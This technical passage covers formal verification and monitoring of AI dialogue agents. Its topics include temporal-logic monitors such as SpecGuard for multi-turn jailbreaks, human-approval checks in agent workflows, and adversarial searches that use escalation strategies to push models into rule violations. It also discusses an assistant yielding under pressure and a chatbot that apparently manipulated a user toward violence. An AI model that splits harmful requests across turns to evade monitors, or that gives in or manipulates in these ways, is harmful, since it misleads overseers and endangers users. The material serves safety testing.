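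The checker runs the automaton alongside the dialogue model. Each state of the combined model, called the product, pairs a dialogue state with an automaton state, and every move updates both. The pattern can occur if and only if a pair containing *violated* is reachable, so the breadth-first search described earlier works unchanged.

As an example, take the pharmacy model and merge Y1 and Y2 into a single state Y, "approved". The merged model cannot tell a reversal from a first answer. It has five states, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs, of which six are reachable:

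- (S, clear)
- (K, clear)
- (N, warned)
- (E, warned)
- (Y, clear)
- (Y, violated)

These are the original six states, with (Y, clear) corresponding to Y1 and (Y, violated) to Y2. A modeller can therefore leave some of the history out of the dialogue model and use the automaton to record only what is needed to check the formula.

This makes the search larger, since the number of pairs can be as high as the product of the two state counts. In the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but short patterns like these need only a few states.

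Instead of building the automaton, one can rewrite the formula after every turn so that it describes what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. Alamdari and colleagues prefer this for monitoring because the remaining formula is readable and they can add rules without rebuilding anything.

An LLM can be given the rule in English and asked whether a transcript breaks it. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a split approach, in which an LLM labels the events and a program checks their order. On simulated tasks such as delivering packages and cooking, even small models using the split approach matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the whole record. In controlled tests, LLMs became less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. However, the program's verdict is guaranteed to be correct only if every label is correct.

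### Adding probabilities

LTL formulas describe single paths, and a checker normally asks whether all paths satisfy them. For an agent that could produce almost any reply, the answer will often be no. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson set out in 1994, can express limits on how often something happens. Its main addition is the operator P, which takes a bound and a statement about paths:

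- P≤0.1 [F Y2]: "the probability of eventually reaching Y2 is at most 0.1"
- P≤0.05 [F≤3 Y2]: "the probability of reaching Y2 within three moves is at most 0.05"

The full syntax has state formulas and path formulas. A state formula is an atomic proposition, a combination of state formulas using "not" and "and", or P⋈p [ψ], where ⋈ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥. The path formula ψ is X φ, φ U φ′ or φ U≤k φ′, where φ and φ′ are state formulas and k is the maximum number of moves. F φ again means "true U φ".

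Suppose every user in the pharmacy model mentions the blood thinner. In K, the assistant advises against ibuprofen with probability 0.96 and approves it with probability 0.04. In N, the assistant gives in with probability 0.05, the user accepts the advice and leaves with probability 0.45, and the conversation stays in N with probability 0.5. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching Y2 from N. Then

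x = 0.05 + 0.5x, so x = 0.1.

The probability of reaching Y2 from the start is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096, so the first formula holds. The second also holds, because the only way to reach Y2 in three moves has probability 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Both Y1 and Y2 contain harmful advice, and the probability of reaching either is 0.04 + 0.096 = 0.136. The assistant therefore stays within a limit of 0.1 for contradictions but exceeds it for harmful advice.

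PCTL requires a P directly around each temporal operator, so it cannot directly express the probability of a longer pattern such as "a warning, then no new information, then an approval". To handle such patterns, the checker builds the product with the automaton as before, keeps the dialogue model's probabilities, and checks P≤0.1 [F violated].

### SpecGuard

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a full set of such formulas. The system it describes, also called SpecGuard, monitors conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful help over several messages, each of which may look innocent on its own. It is a runtime monitor, not a model checker, but it uses the kind of formulas and automata described above.

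SpecGuard uses 15 atomic propositions. Two describe the conversation history, six describe the user's current message and seven describe the reply. The propositions include "the user pursues a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue", "the reply contains procedural detail" and "the reply effectively refuses". The labeller is a conventional program that applies 52 text-matching rules and six further rules that connect their results.

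Ten formulas combine the propositions. Four concern a single turn and have the form F(B), where B is a combination of facts about one message and its reply. Each needs an automaton with two states, "not yet" and "violated". The other six concern adjacent turns and have the form F(H ∧ X G), "at some turn H holds, and at the next turn G holds". In one of them, the user states a harmful objective in one turn, then in the next asks the model to continue and receives detailed help. These formulas need a third automaton state, which records that H held in the previous turn. If G does not hold in the next turn, the automaton returns to its initial state unless H holds again. For longer gaps, a history proposition records that an earlier turn established the objective.

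No single proposition decides the verdict, and every formula requires evidence from the reply, so a harmful request alone never triggers an alarm. Li and colleagues excluded 11 candidate propositions, such as "the response is unsafe", because they already contained the verdict. Inserting these propositions into 5,000 random traces changed no verdicts. The separation of facts from verdicts is still incomplete. For instance, the definition of "targeted content" refers to "harmful content", so the labeller has to make part of the safety judgement.

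The evaluation used 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table compares SpecGuard with whichever of four open guard models had the highest F1, a score that combines the share of harmful conversations detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Benchmark | SpecGuard: detected | SpecGuard: false alarms | Best guard model: detected | Best guard model: false alarms |
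|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The comparison favours SpecGuard, because the guard models judged each turn separately while SpecGuard had access to the conversation history. The SafeMTData figures also measure something slightly different, because that benchmark counts any attempted attack as positive, even if the model refuses at the end.

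A fairer test of the temporal formulas keeps the labels fixed and changes only the formulas. Adding the six adjacent-turn formulas to the four single-turn ones detected 25, 172 and 184 more positive conversations on the three benchmarks, in the order of the table, and raised 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. The adjacent-turn formulas therefore add many detections in English, but the single-turn formulas make nearly all the detections on the Chinese benchmark.

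A false-alarm rate of 10.7% could be a serious problem in practice. If one conversation in a hundred were harmful, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct at the English SafeDialBench rates. Ordinary conversations may trigger fewer alarms than the benchmark conversations do, but this would need measuring.

### How formulas go wrong

F(against ∧ approved) is too broad as a definition of contradiction because it also flags an assistant that takes back its advice after the user's doctor has stopped the blood thinner. Similarly, Li and colleagues warn that a rule that flags any mention of a risky topic alongside a request for instructions would raise too many false alarms.

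It can also be too narrow. F(warns ∧ X approves) catches an assistant that gives in on the next turn, but not one that repeats its warning once and then gives in. One can find both errors by writing short sample conversations, deciding by hand which ones break the rule, and running the formula on them. The four cases in the contradiction table would make a good start.

Some formulas pass for trivial reasons. The six-state pharmacy model satisfies the rule against approving ibuprofen before checking for dangers only because it has no move from S to an approval. The rule would pass in this model even if the real assistant were careless. Before trusting a passing result, the modeller should check whether the model allows the agent to break the rule.

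An assistant that never gives advice would also satisfy all three rules. To exclude it, the modeller can add G(danger → F(against ∨ approved)), which requires the assistant to eventually give clear advice whenever it knows of a danger. Dantas and colleagues apply the same principle to agents that carry out tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly and safely. In one study they reviewed, agents met that standard on fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings, even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked.

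A formula may use a proposition that already states the verdict. F(harmful_advice) is well-formed, but it leaves the whole decision to the labeller, and the logic adds nothing. If *danger*, *checked* and *approved* are separate propositions, a reviewer can compare each one with the transcript and see which of them caused the alarm.

People also misread the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) catalogues the mistakes learners make with LTL, such as leaving out necessary parentheses. A formula without a temporal operator describes only the first step of a path, but some learners may have assumed that a formula can start matching partway through. Without a G in front, the formula danger → ¬approved is true of every pharmacy conversation, because the assistant has no information about any danger at the first step.

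Even published definitions of φ U ψ differ. The usual one requires φ to hold only before the step at which ψ becomes true, but *ShieldAgent* (2025), which uses LTLf rules to check agents' actions, requires φ to hold at that step as well. The refund rule therefore allows a policy check and a refund in the same turn under the usual definition but not under *ShieldAgent*'s.

An LLM that writes the formulas may get their meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Planning languages describe tasks and actions, so the rate for temporal logic may be different. But a formula with the wrong meaning can still be syntactically valid, and the checker will then give a correct result for a property other than the intended one.

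## Checking dialogues whose rules are written down

A model checker checks a formula against a model of the dialogue. This model is easiest to obtain when a designer has already specified the allowed moves, as in scripted chatbots, communication protocols for software agents and some LLM agents. Most of the work is then translating the design into the model checker's input language.

### From a flow diagram to model-checker input

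Suppose a designer draws the pharmacy assistant as a flow diagram with six boxes:

- *greet*: The user asks for ibuprofen. New customers go to *question*, but customers who say they have bought it before go straight to *approve*.
- *question*: The assistant asks about other medicines. Users who take a blood thinner go to *warn*, users who take nothing else go to *approve*, and users who don't know go to *unsure*.
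- *unsure*: The assistant tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The designer forgot to draw an arrow out of this box.
- *warn* and *approve*: The assistant gives its advice, and the conversation moves to *done*.

SPIN, a widely used model checker, takes its input in a language called PROMELA. The diagram translates almost line by line:

```
mtype = { greet, question, unsure, warn, approve, done };
mtype box = greet;
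bool checked = false;

active proctype assistant() {
  do
  :: box == greet    -> checked = true; box = question  /* new customer */
  :: box == greet    -> box = approve                   /* bought it before */
  :: box == question -> box = warn                      /* takes a blood thinner */
  :: box == question -> box = approve                   /* takes nothing else */
  :: box == question -> box = unsure                    /* does not know */
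  :: box == warn     -> box = done
  :: box == approve  -> box = done
  :: box == done     -> break
  od
}

ltl ask_first { [] ((box == approve) -> checked) }
```

Each line that begins with two colons is a possible move, with its condition before the arrow and its effect after it. When several conditions are true at once, SPIN explores all of those moves, so the model covers every answer the user can give. The last line is the rule G(approve → checked), where G is written as `[]` in SPIN's syntax.

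One run searches for states where the program gets stuck before its proper end, and returns the path *greet*, *question*, *unsure*. A separate run checks the rule and returns a path with a single move, from *greet* to *approve*, in which the assistant approves ibuprofen for a returning customer without asking about other medicines. A tester who played a new customer with a clear answer would have missed both faults.

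To repair the flow, the designer sends returning customers to *question* and adds a move from *unsure* to *done*. Both checks then pass. They would also pass if the designer had connected *unsure* to *approve*, which would be dangerous, because *checked* records that the assistant asked the question and stays true when the user has no answer. To rule out this bad repair, the designer needs another fact that records whether the user answered.

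### Leaving the agents' decisions open

In many protocols the agents also make decisions, and the designer may not know how. Christopher Walton's *Model Checking Agent Dialogues* (2004) handles this simply for programs that negotiate with each other. Walton's protocol language, MAP, specifies which messages each agent may send and when, but leaves choices such as whether to accept a price to outside programs called decision procedures.

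In the paper's example, a seller makes an offer. The buyer can accept it, reject it or propose another price, and the seller then has the same three options. A translator turns each agent into a PROMELA process and its incoming messages into a queue. MAP and PROMELA don't match exactly. For instance, a MAP agent can pick out any message that fits, while a PROMELA queue releases messages in order, so the translated program has to take messages out, compare them and put back the ones that don't fit. Each decision procedure becomes an open choice between yes and no, and SPIN explores the consequences of both.

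Walton mainly checked that every agent eventually reaches a valid end:

G F(end₁ ∧ end₂ ∧ …)

A process that fails stops just before its end state, so a failure also violates the formula. The two sides could bargain forever, so Walton capped the negotiation at 50 cycles to keep the search within the available 1 GB of memory.

The check found a fault at the start of the negotiation. The seller calls a procedure, `getValue()`, to get its opening price. The designer had assumed that this call always succeeds, but the translation also allowed for failure, in which case the seller stops with an error and the buyer times out waiting for an offer. Walton added a type of procedure to MAP that cannot fail, and the amended protocol passed. However, whoever writes `getValue()` now has to make sure that it always returns a price.

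Walton reports that model checking uncovered problems in several protocols that simulation had missed, but doesn't say how many. The method can show that a negotiation ends, but not that the outcome is good. A rule such as "the buyer never pays more than its budget" would fail, because the model leaves the buyer free to accept any price. Walton could check rules specific to one protocol only by writing the decision procedures into the model by hand.

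In a follow-up, *Verifiable Agent Dialogues*, Walton (2005) uses the same kind of translation to prove termination, correctness and liveness (that required events eventually happen). In *Model Checking Command Dialogues*, Medellin, Atkinson and McBurney apply model checkers to a protocol in which an agent that receives a command can question it, challenge it or argue against complying.

### Chatbot flows

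Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, apply model checking to chatbots whose behaviour depends on the context of the conversation. They argue that such flows branch too much for tests to cover every path, and that a design error found late can force developers to rebuild the whole flow. They provide templates and a mapping from chatbot elements to those of the model checker Uppaal. Developers use these to model the conversation in Uppaal and check it before writing the chatbot.

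A Uppaal model, as *UPPAAi* (2026) describes it, is a network of automata with clocks, variables and short pieces of code. Uppaal's queries cover the same ground as the two SPIN runs. For a Uppaal version of the pharmacy flow, they would be:

| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A[] not deadlock` | No reachable state is stuck |
| `A[] (Assistant.approve imply checked)` | The assistant never approves ibuprofen without having asked |
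| `E<> Assistant.approve` | Some path leads to an approval |

The third query is needed because the second would also hold in a model that never reaches *approve*. The modeller also has to give *done* a move back to itself, or Uppaal will count every finished conversation as stuck. The modeller can later reuse the model for questions about probability, because Uppaal 5.0 also supports statistical model checking and Markov decision processes.

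Silva and colleagues tried their method on a hotel-booking chatbot and asked a few developers with different levels of experience for feedback. The developers said it helped them prototype conversations and refine requirements, and revealed branching logic they could reuse in the implementation. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, add that these developers found the learning curve acceptable. This is reasonable evidence that developers can use the method, but a few people's opinions are weak evidence of how many faults it would find that ordinary testing misses. An earlier project, *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020), also used Uppaal to check a coronavirus chatbot's state machine.

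Gatti and colleagues, whose own work concerns runtime checks, describe how traditional chatbots work. A machine-learning classifier sorts each user message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "book a room", and a decision program then picks a response that a developer designed in advance. Someone can therefore read every reply before the chatbot goes live. Checking the flow shows the order in which replies can appear, but not whether the classifier picks the right intent. If a user says "I'm on warfarin", which is a blood thinner, and the classifier labels this "takes nothing else", the assistant approves ibuprofen without breaking the rule.

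### Putting the user's beliefs in the state

These models record what has happened in the conversation, but some harms depend on what the user comes to believe. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) therefore adds beliefs to the state. Its example is a real exchange between a chatbot and a man who later received a nine-year sentence over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He wrote that he thought killing her was his purpose, and the chatbot called this very wise. When he asked why, it replied that he was very well trained.

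The state contains four arguments, one for each message, and the links between them. "Very wise" supports "it is my purpose", the man's question attacks "very wise", and the remark about his training attacks the question. The state also records which arguments and links each participant believes or disbelieves. Beliefs carry over from one step to the next unless one of two rules changes them:

- If someone believes p, believes that p supports q, and does not believe that anything attacks q, they will believe q at the next step.
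- If someone believes p, believes that p attacks q, and does not believe that anything supports q, they will disbelieve q at the next step.

Each argument also has a strength between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. A belief changes when the strength crosses a threshold, set at 0.3 in the example.

A dialogue counts as successful manipulation if, for some argument, the user's belief changes and the agent shows both intent and concealment. Intent means that the agent believes the user will believe the argument at the next step. Concealment means that the agent's remark affects its target only through a chain of other arguments, and the user doesn't believe the two are directly linked. The remark about training meets the concealment condition because it supports "very wise" only by answering the man's question. Over the dialogue, the strength of "it is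 my purpose" for the man rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the analysis classifies the dialogue as successful manipulation.

That verdict depends heavily on beliefs that nobody observed. The analysis counts the chatbot's praise and the man's opening message as lies because it assumes that the chatbot disbelieved its praise and that the man at first disbelieved his statement about his purpose. Other assumptions could give another verdict, and the transcript doesn't show which are right. For an LLM, it is not even clear what the record of its beliefs should contain.

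Brännström and colleagues trace only this dialogue, without searching alternatives. A search looks feasible for an example of this size. It has four arguments and three links, and each of the two participants can believe, disbelieve or have no view on each one. That gives 3^14, or about 4.8 million, combinations, not counting beliefs about the other's beliefs. One could also leave the user's starting beliefs open, as Walton did with decisions. The checker would then look for any starting beliefs from which the agent's allowed moves lead to manipulation, which seems more useful than a verdict based on one guess at what the user believes.

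### Workflows for LLM agents

Nieves and colleagues' complaint that LLM agents have no explicit rules applies to some agents more than others. Many developers now put the LLM inside a workflow graph, in which a program controls the order of the steps. A step may be an LLM call, a call to another tool, a branching point or an approval by a person. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) extract such graphs automatically from agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. This saves a fair amount of work, since they estimate that a hand-written PROMELA version of one email-sorting agent, with 8 steps and 7 arrows between them, takes about 60 lines.

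That agent has the same kind of fault as the pharmacy flow. Its developer added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends the replies. Agentproof returns the path from the start through classification and routing to the drafting step, where processing silently stops.

Agentproof can also check whether a person must approve a sensitive action. It deletes every human-approval step from the graph and searches from the start. If the sensitive action is still reachable, at least one path avoids approval. This check is optional. The basic check is much weaker because it only tests whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere.

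Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves. It found that five had structural faults and ten had no human-approval step, though some of those ten arguably didn't need one. Since they designed the set to include faults, these numbers don't measure how common faults are in real agents. Their comparison of exhaustive search with random testing is more informative. They wrote 15 rules about events and checked them by both methods, using ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation of the two main kinds of rule that the random runs found, plus a missing review of a drafted email that the runs missed. No search needed more than 24 combined states. Even on artificial graphs with 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second, so size is unlikely to be an obstacle for this kind of model.

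Agentproof's rules are a weaker point. In its rule language, "draft email → F human review" is broken only if the agent drafts a second email before anyone has reviewed the first. An agent that drafts one email, sends it without review and finishes would pass, whereas under LTLf the missing review would be a violation. Another of the 15 rules, "deploy → F approve", requires approval after software goes live, though it was presumably meant to require approval before. Xavier and colleagues treat the fact that all 15 rules fit their language as a sign that it is expressive enough, but they acknowledge that the same team wrote both the rules and the language.

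The extracted model also leaves out the conditions at branching points. Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it doesn't miss paths through the graph but may return spurious counterexamples. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies an approval step only if the step's name contains "human", and otherwise labels it an LLM call. Some frameworks let an agent change its workflow while running, and the result then no longer applies until the check is repeated.

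The largest omission is the text that the LLM writes, which Xavier and colleagues deliberately exclude. *Lean4Agent* (2026) partly addresses this. It gives each step conditions that must be true before it and conditions that should be true afterwards, then checks that the steps fit together. For the pharmacy assistant, one condition might be that the list of medicines contains everything the user mentioned. The check assumes that the LLM performs each step correctly. Where a condition has no precise definition, *Lean4Agent* keeps a plain-language explanation for an LLM to judge later. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's whole task.

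### When an LLM writes the replies

Suppose the shop puts an LLM into the repaired pharmacy flow. The LLM interprets the user's answers and writes the replies, while a program moves the conversation from box to box. The flow still never reaches *approve* before *question*, whichever LLM the shop uses, because the model of the flow left every branch open. The shop can therefore switch to a new LLM without repeating the check.

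Checking the written rules works only if the program controls the dialogue's moves. If the flow is only described in the LLM's prompt, the LLM may not follow it, as Zhang and colleagues found in their project-management test, and the result of the check no longer applies.

Even with a program in control, the proposition *approve* now means only that the program has entered the *approve* box. In the *warn* box, the LLM might write "it's best avoided, but a low dose should be fine", which gives the user an approval that isn't in the model being checked. The LLM can also misread an answer and send the conversation down the wrong branch, just as the classifier could in a traditional chatbot.

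The shop could have a pharmacist write the warning and let the program display it unchanged. The guarantee would then cover the wording of that message, as it did for scripted chatbots, but the message couldn't adapt to what the user has just said. Actions are easier to control than wording. In the refund example, a program can block the payment until someone has checked the purchase date, whatever the LLM writes. But it can't prevent the LLM from promising the refund in the meantime, unless something also checks the text before the customer sees it.

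## Exploring an agent's replies turn by turn

Once an LLM writes the replies, checking the written rules no longer covers everything the user reads. The formal model must also include what the LLM does in each state, and the most direct way to find out is to put the LLM in that state and read its reply. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) automates this for LLMs that play small games. Its program builds a model from the LLM's answers and passes it to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

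### Building a model by querying the LLM

The person running the check supplies a Markov decision process that describes the game, a PCTL formula for the safety rule, and two functions. An encoder I turns a state s into a prompt, and a parser O turns the LLM's reply into an action. If f is the LLM, its action in state s is

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

One of the games, Frozen Lake, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid of ice with cells numbered 0 to 15. The player starts in cell 0, wants to reach a frisbee in cell 15 and has to avoid holes in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes sideways. The program works as follows:

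1. Take a state that has not been examined yet, starting with cell 0.
2. Write it as a prompt that explains the grid, gives the current position and asks for the name of one action.
3. Query the LLM and parse its reply as left, right, up or down. If the reply contains no valid action, use a default action or report an error.
4. Add only the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities. For example, going right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, to the hole in cell 5, or back to cell 1 because the edge of the grid blocks the way.
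5. Repeat until no unexamined states remain, then pass the model to Storm.

The result is a Markov chain because the LLM's replies determine every choice left open in the game. Storm then computes the probability of the bad outcome over the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out, simulation could only estimate this probability from sampled paths.

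Gross and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they also checked agents trained on each game by trial and error.

| Bad outcome | Probability with an LLM | States | Time | Probability with the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 6–11 | 5–34 seconds | 0 |
| Frozen Lake player falls into the water | 0.96–0.98 for four models, 0 for Mistral | 4–17 | 0.5 seconds to 4.2 hours | 0.18 |
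| Stock trader goes bankrupt | 0.15 for Llama 3.2, 0 for three models, no result for DeepSeek-R1 within five hours | 48–691 | 8–678 seconds for completed checks | 0 |

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores matter less than how the method behaved. Waiting for the LLM took up nearly all the run time. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest model, but it generates reasoning before each answer and took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

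Some of the zeros are also less reassuring than they look. Mistral never fell into the water, but it could reach only four states, too few to get to the frisbee six steps from the start. In the taxi game, DeepSeek-R1 gave an invalid action in two cases, so its perfect score may be partly due to the default action. The verification result applies to the LLM together with its encoder and parser.

### What changes in a conversation

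One query per state is enough in these games under two assumptions: the LLM's choice depends only on the current state, and the same prompt always produces the same reply. Gross and colleagues ensured the second by fixing the random seeds. The games' rules also determine what can happen after each action. In a conversation, neither assumption holds, and what happens next depends on a user who can write anything.

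*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an LLM's previous reply affects the next one. The researchers recorded whether the model refused each request in a long conversation and treated the sequence as a two-state Markov chain. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused with an average probability of 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after any other reply. Part of this 0.57 gap probably arose because similar questions were next to each other. When the researchers held the question fixed and varied only what came before it, the gap for one of the models was 0.17. Replies two and three turns back also had an effect, though a smaller one, so a state that records only the last turn loses some information.

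Fixing the seed reduces the computation needed for exploration, but the result then holds for only one of the many replies that users might receive. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that refused every harmful request when they always chose the most likely next token, yet for one of them the probability of a harmful reply was still 0.211. Even with fixed settings, the output can vary with how the server groups requests, according to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a test can therefore pass once and fail the next time, although nobody has changed the agent.

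A program that explores the pharmacy assistant should therefore draw many replies in each state. It would store a transcript that leads to the state, add a user message, draw the replies and have a labeller sort them into moves. It would then use the share of replies that make each move as that move's probability.

Merging transcripts into a few states allows the turn-by-turn exploration to end. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses simple rules to merge transcripts of support conversations. The rules also record which checks the agent has made, based on its own messages.

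Merging creates a problem that the games didn't have. A prompt can describe a Frozen Lake cell completely, but the pharmacy assistant works from a transcript, and many different transcripts lead to N, the state in which it has advised against ibuprofen. Replacing the transcript with a short summary would test the assistant on a prompt it never receives in use. It is safer to sample replies to several transcripts that lead to N and compare the results. A large difference would be a reason to split N.

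### Solving the pharmacy model

Suppose the exploration produces the following probabilities, which are invented and differ from those in the earlier PCTL example:

| Move | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| S to K | 0.99 | The assistant asks about other medicines, and the user mentions the blood thinner |
| S to Y1 | 0.01 | The assistant approves ibuprofen straight away |
| K to N | 0.98 | The assistant advises against ibuprofen |
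| K to Y1 | 0.02 | The assistant approves ibuprofen despite the blood thinner |
| N to E | 0.70 | The user accepts the advice and leaves |
| N to N | 0.25 | The user asks again, and the assistant repeats its advice |
| N to Y2 | 0.05 | The user asks again, and the assistant gives in |

The shortest counterexample to the rule against harmful approval (Y1 or Y2) is the single move from S to Y1, in which the assistant approves ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. This happens in 1 conversation in 100. The most likely harmful path is S, K, N, Y2, with a probability of 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.049, so the shortest counterexample isn't necessarily the most urgent to fix.

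If the rule allows harmful approval in up to 5% of conversations, no single path is probable enough to break it, so the counterexample is a set of paths. Adding S, K, Y1 (probability about 0.020) to the most likely path brings the total to 0.068, which is over the limit.

To find the total probability of harm, let h(s) be the probability of eventually reaching Y1 or Y2 from state s. Each state gives one equation:

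- h(N) = 0.05 + 0.25 h(N), so h(N) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.0667
- h(K) = 0.02 + 0.98 h(N) ≈ 0.0853
- h(S) = 0.01 + 0.99 h(K) ≈ 0.0945

More precisely, h(S) is 0.09448. Reversals under pressure, which end in Y2, contribute 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.0667 ≈ 0.065 of this, and conversations that end in Y1 contribute the remaining 0.030.

The shop could remove the shortest counterexample by having a program send the question about other medicines as a fixed first message. If users always answer it fully, every conversation reaches K, and the probability of harm falls to h(K), about 0.085. The table compares this with halving the rate at which the assistant gives in, from 0.05 to 0.025, with those users accepting the advice instead:

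| Version of the assistant | Y1 per 10,000 conversations | Y2 per 10,000 conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 298 | 647 | 945 |
| Question always first | 200 | 653 | 853 |
| Gives in half as often | 298 | 323 | 621 |
| Both changes | 200 | 327 | 527 |

Asking the question first slightly increases the number of reversals, because more users reach the warning. With a limit of 0.09, the original assistant would fail and the one that always asks first would pass, even though the second gives in to pressure just as readily.

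### How persistent a user to assume

The figures for N combine the behaviour of the user and the assistant. Users ask again with probability 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the assistant gives in to one such request in six (0.05 / 0.30). The 0.30 could change a lot with a different group of users.

Simulated users are one way to estimate how often customers would ask a pharmacy assistant again, but they may not behave like real users. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw pairs of dialogues, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They identified the real user over 98% of the time when a general-purpose LLM played the simulated one, but did no better than chance when the simulator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the role. This result doesn't establish that the trained model would ask again as often as real customers do.

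The alternative is to assume the worst user. In this model, that is someone who never accepts the advice and keeps asking. The probability that the assistant gives in within k requests is 1 − (5/6)^k, so the result depends heavily on the depth limit:

| Repeat requests allowed | Probability of harmful approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 1 |

With no limit on the number of turns, any assistant that has a fixed chance of giving in to each request will eventually give in. A worst-case check therefore needs a limit that the shop can justify, such as the number of turns after which the program ends the chat.

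The depth limit matters much less for the ordinary user. After five moves, the probability of harm has reached 0.0935, and only about 1.5% of conversations are still in N. Counting all of those as harmful gives an upper bound of 0.109.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, make a similar calculation for attackers who adapt to each reply. If the agent has at least a 0.95 probability of staying safe in each turn, its guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is only 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 over ten turns and 0.08 over 50. They prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the conversation. Grouping similar histories can improve the guarantee if most turns stay within groups where the agent is safer. In one example, this raises it from 0.12 to 0.24 over 20 turns. However,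 the guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a reference message, not users who think of new arguments.

Nobody can try every possible user message, but a program can search for damaging ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, did this for mental health support in Chinese, with conversations of up to 15 turns. Before each further user message, their program simulates up to 20 continuations. Each step of a continuation uses one of ten strategies, such as stressing urgency or starting with a small request and escalating. One LLM plays the user and also judges whether the reply breaks an ethical rule. After trying every strategy at a given point, the program prefers the one with the highest value of

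W/N + 1.414 √(ln M / N),

where W is the total reward for that strategy, N is the number of times the program has tried it and M is the number of visits to the point it branches from. The first term favours strategies that have produced violations or risky replies, and the second favours those with few tries.

With Qwen3-32B as the target and the same number of queries, the search found violations in 55.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% when the program picked strategies at random. Many failures came after the first reply. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in its first reply in 7.5% of scenarios and at some point in the conversation in 31.0%. The judge agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample of 100 conversations, so some of these violations are probably false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that the rates reflect adversarial testing and not ordinary use. A better search might also find more violations,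 so the rates are not a true worst case.

### Replies that never came up

A sampled exploration contains only the moves the LLM happened to make. In the pharmacy model, the assistant approves ibuprofen straight away with probability 0.01. If the program draws 20 replies in S, the chance that none of them is an approval is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. Most explorations of that size would therefore miss the shortest counterexample.

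| True probability of the reply | Missed in 20 draws | Missed in 100 draws | Missed in 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If exploration misses the move from S to Y1, the resulting model is the same as for an assistant that always asks the question first. In both cases, S leads only to K, and the calculated probability of harm is about 0.085. The original assistant would then pass the limit of 0.09, although its true probability of harm is above it. A modeller who sees no move from S to Y1 therefore needs to know whether a program rules it out or whether it never came up during exploration.

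A missed reply can also hide everything that follows it. If the assistant occasionally suggested a different painkiller, and the program never drew that reply, the model would contain none of the conversations about that painkiller. The same applies to user messages that the program never tried.

More draws make the exploration less likely to miss a given reply, and a confidence interval can put an upper limit on the probability of an unseen reply, but neither can rule out such a reply. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not appear in 300 draws, but an assistant that meets the same situation 10,000 times a day would give that reply about ten times daily.

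Moves that did appear are much stronger evidence because the agent made them. A path built from them may still be spurious if merging has joined the beginning of one conversation to the end of another. Replaying the whole path would test this.

### The nearest tools in 2026

As of December 2026, no published tool appears to explore free-form LLM dialogue turn by turn, merge the results into states and pass them to a model checker. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) applies model checking to LLMs that explain decisions, but not to conversations.

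The closest system is AgentEval, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. It exchanges messages with an agent through the agent's chat interface, without access to its code or prompts. An LLM labels each reply by activity, so that differently worded requests for a booking reference become one node in a graph. The edges record which activity followed which, how often, and what the user did in between.

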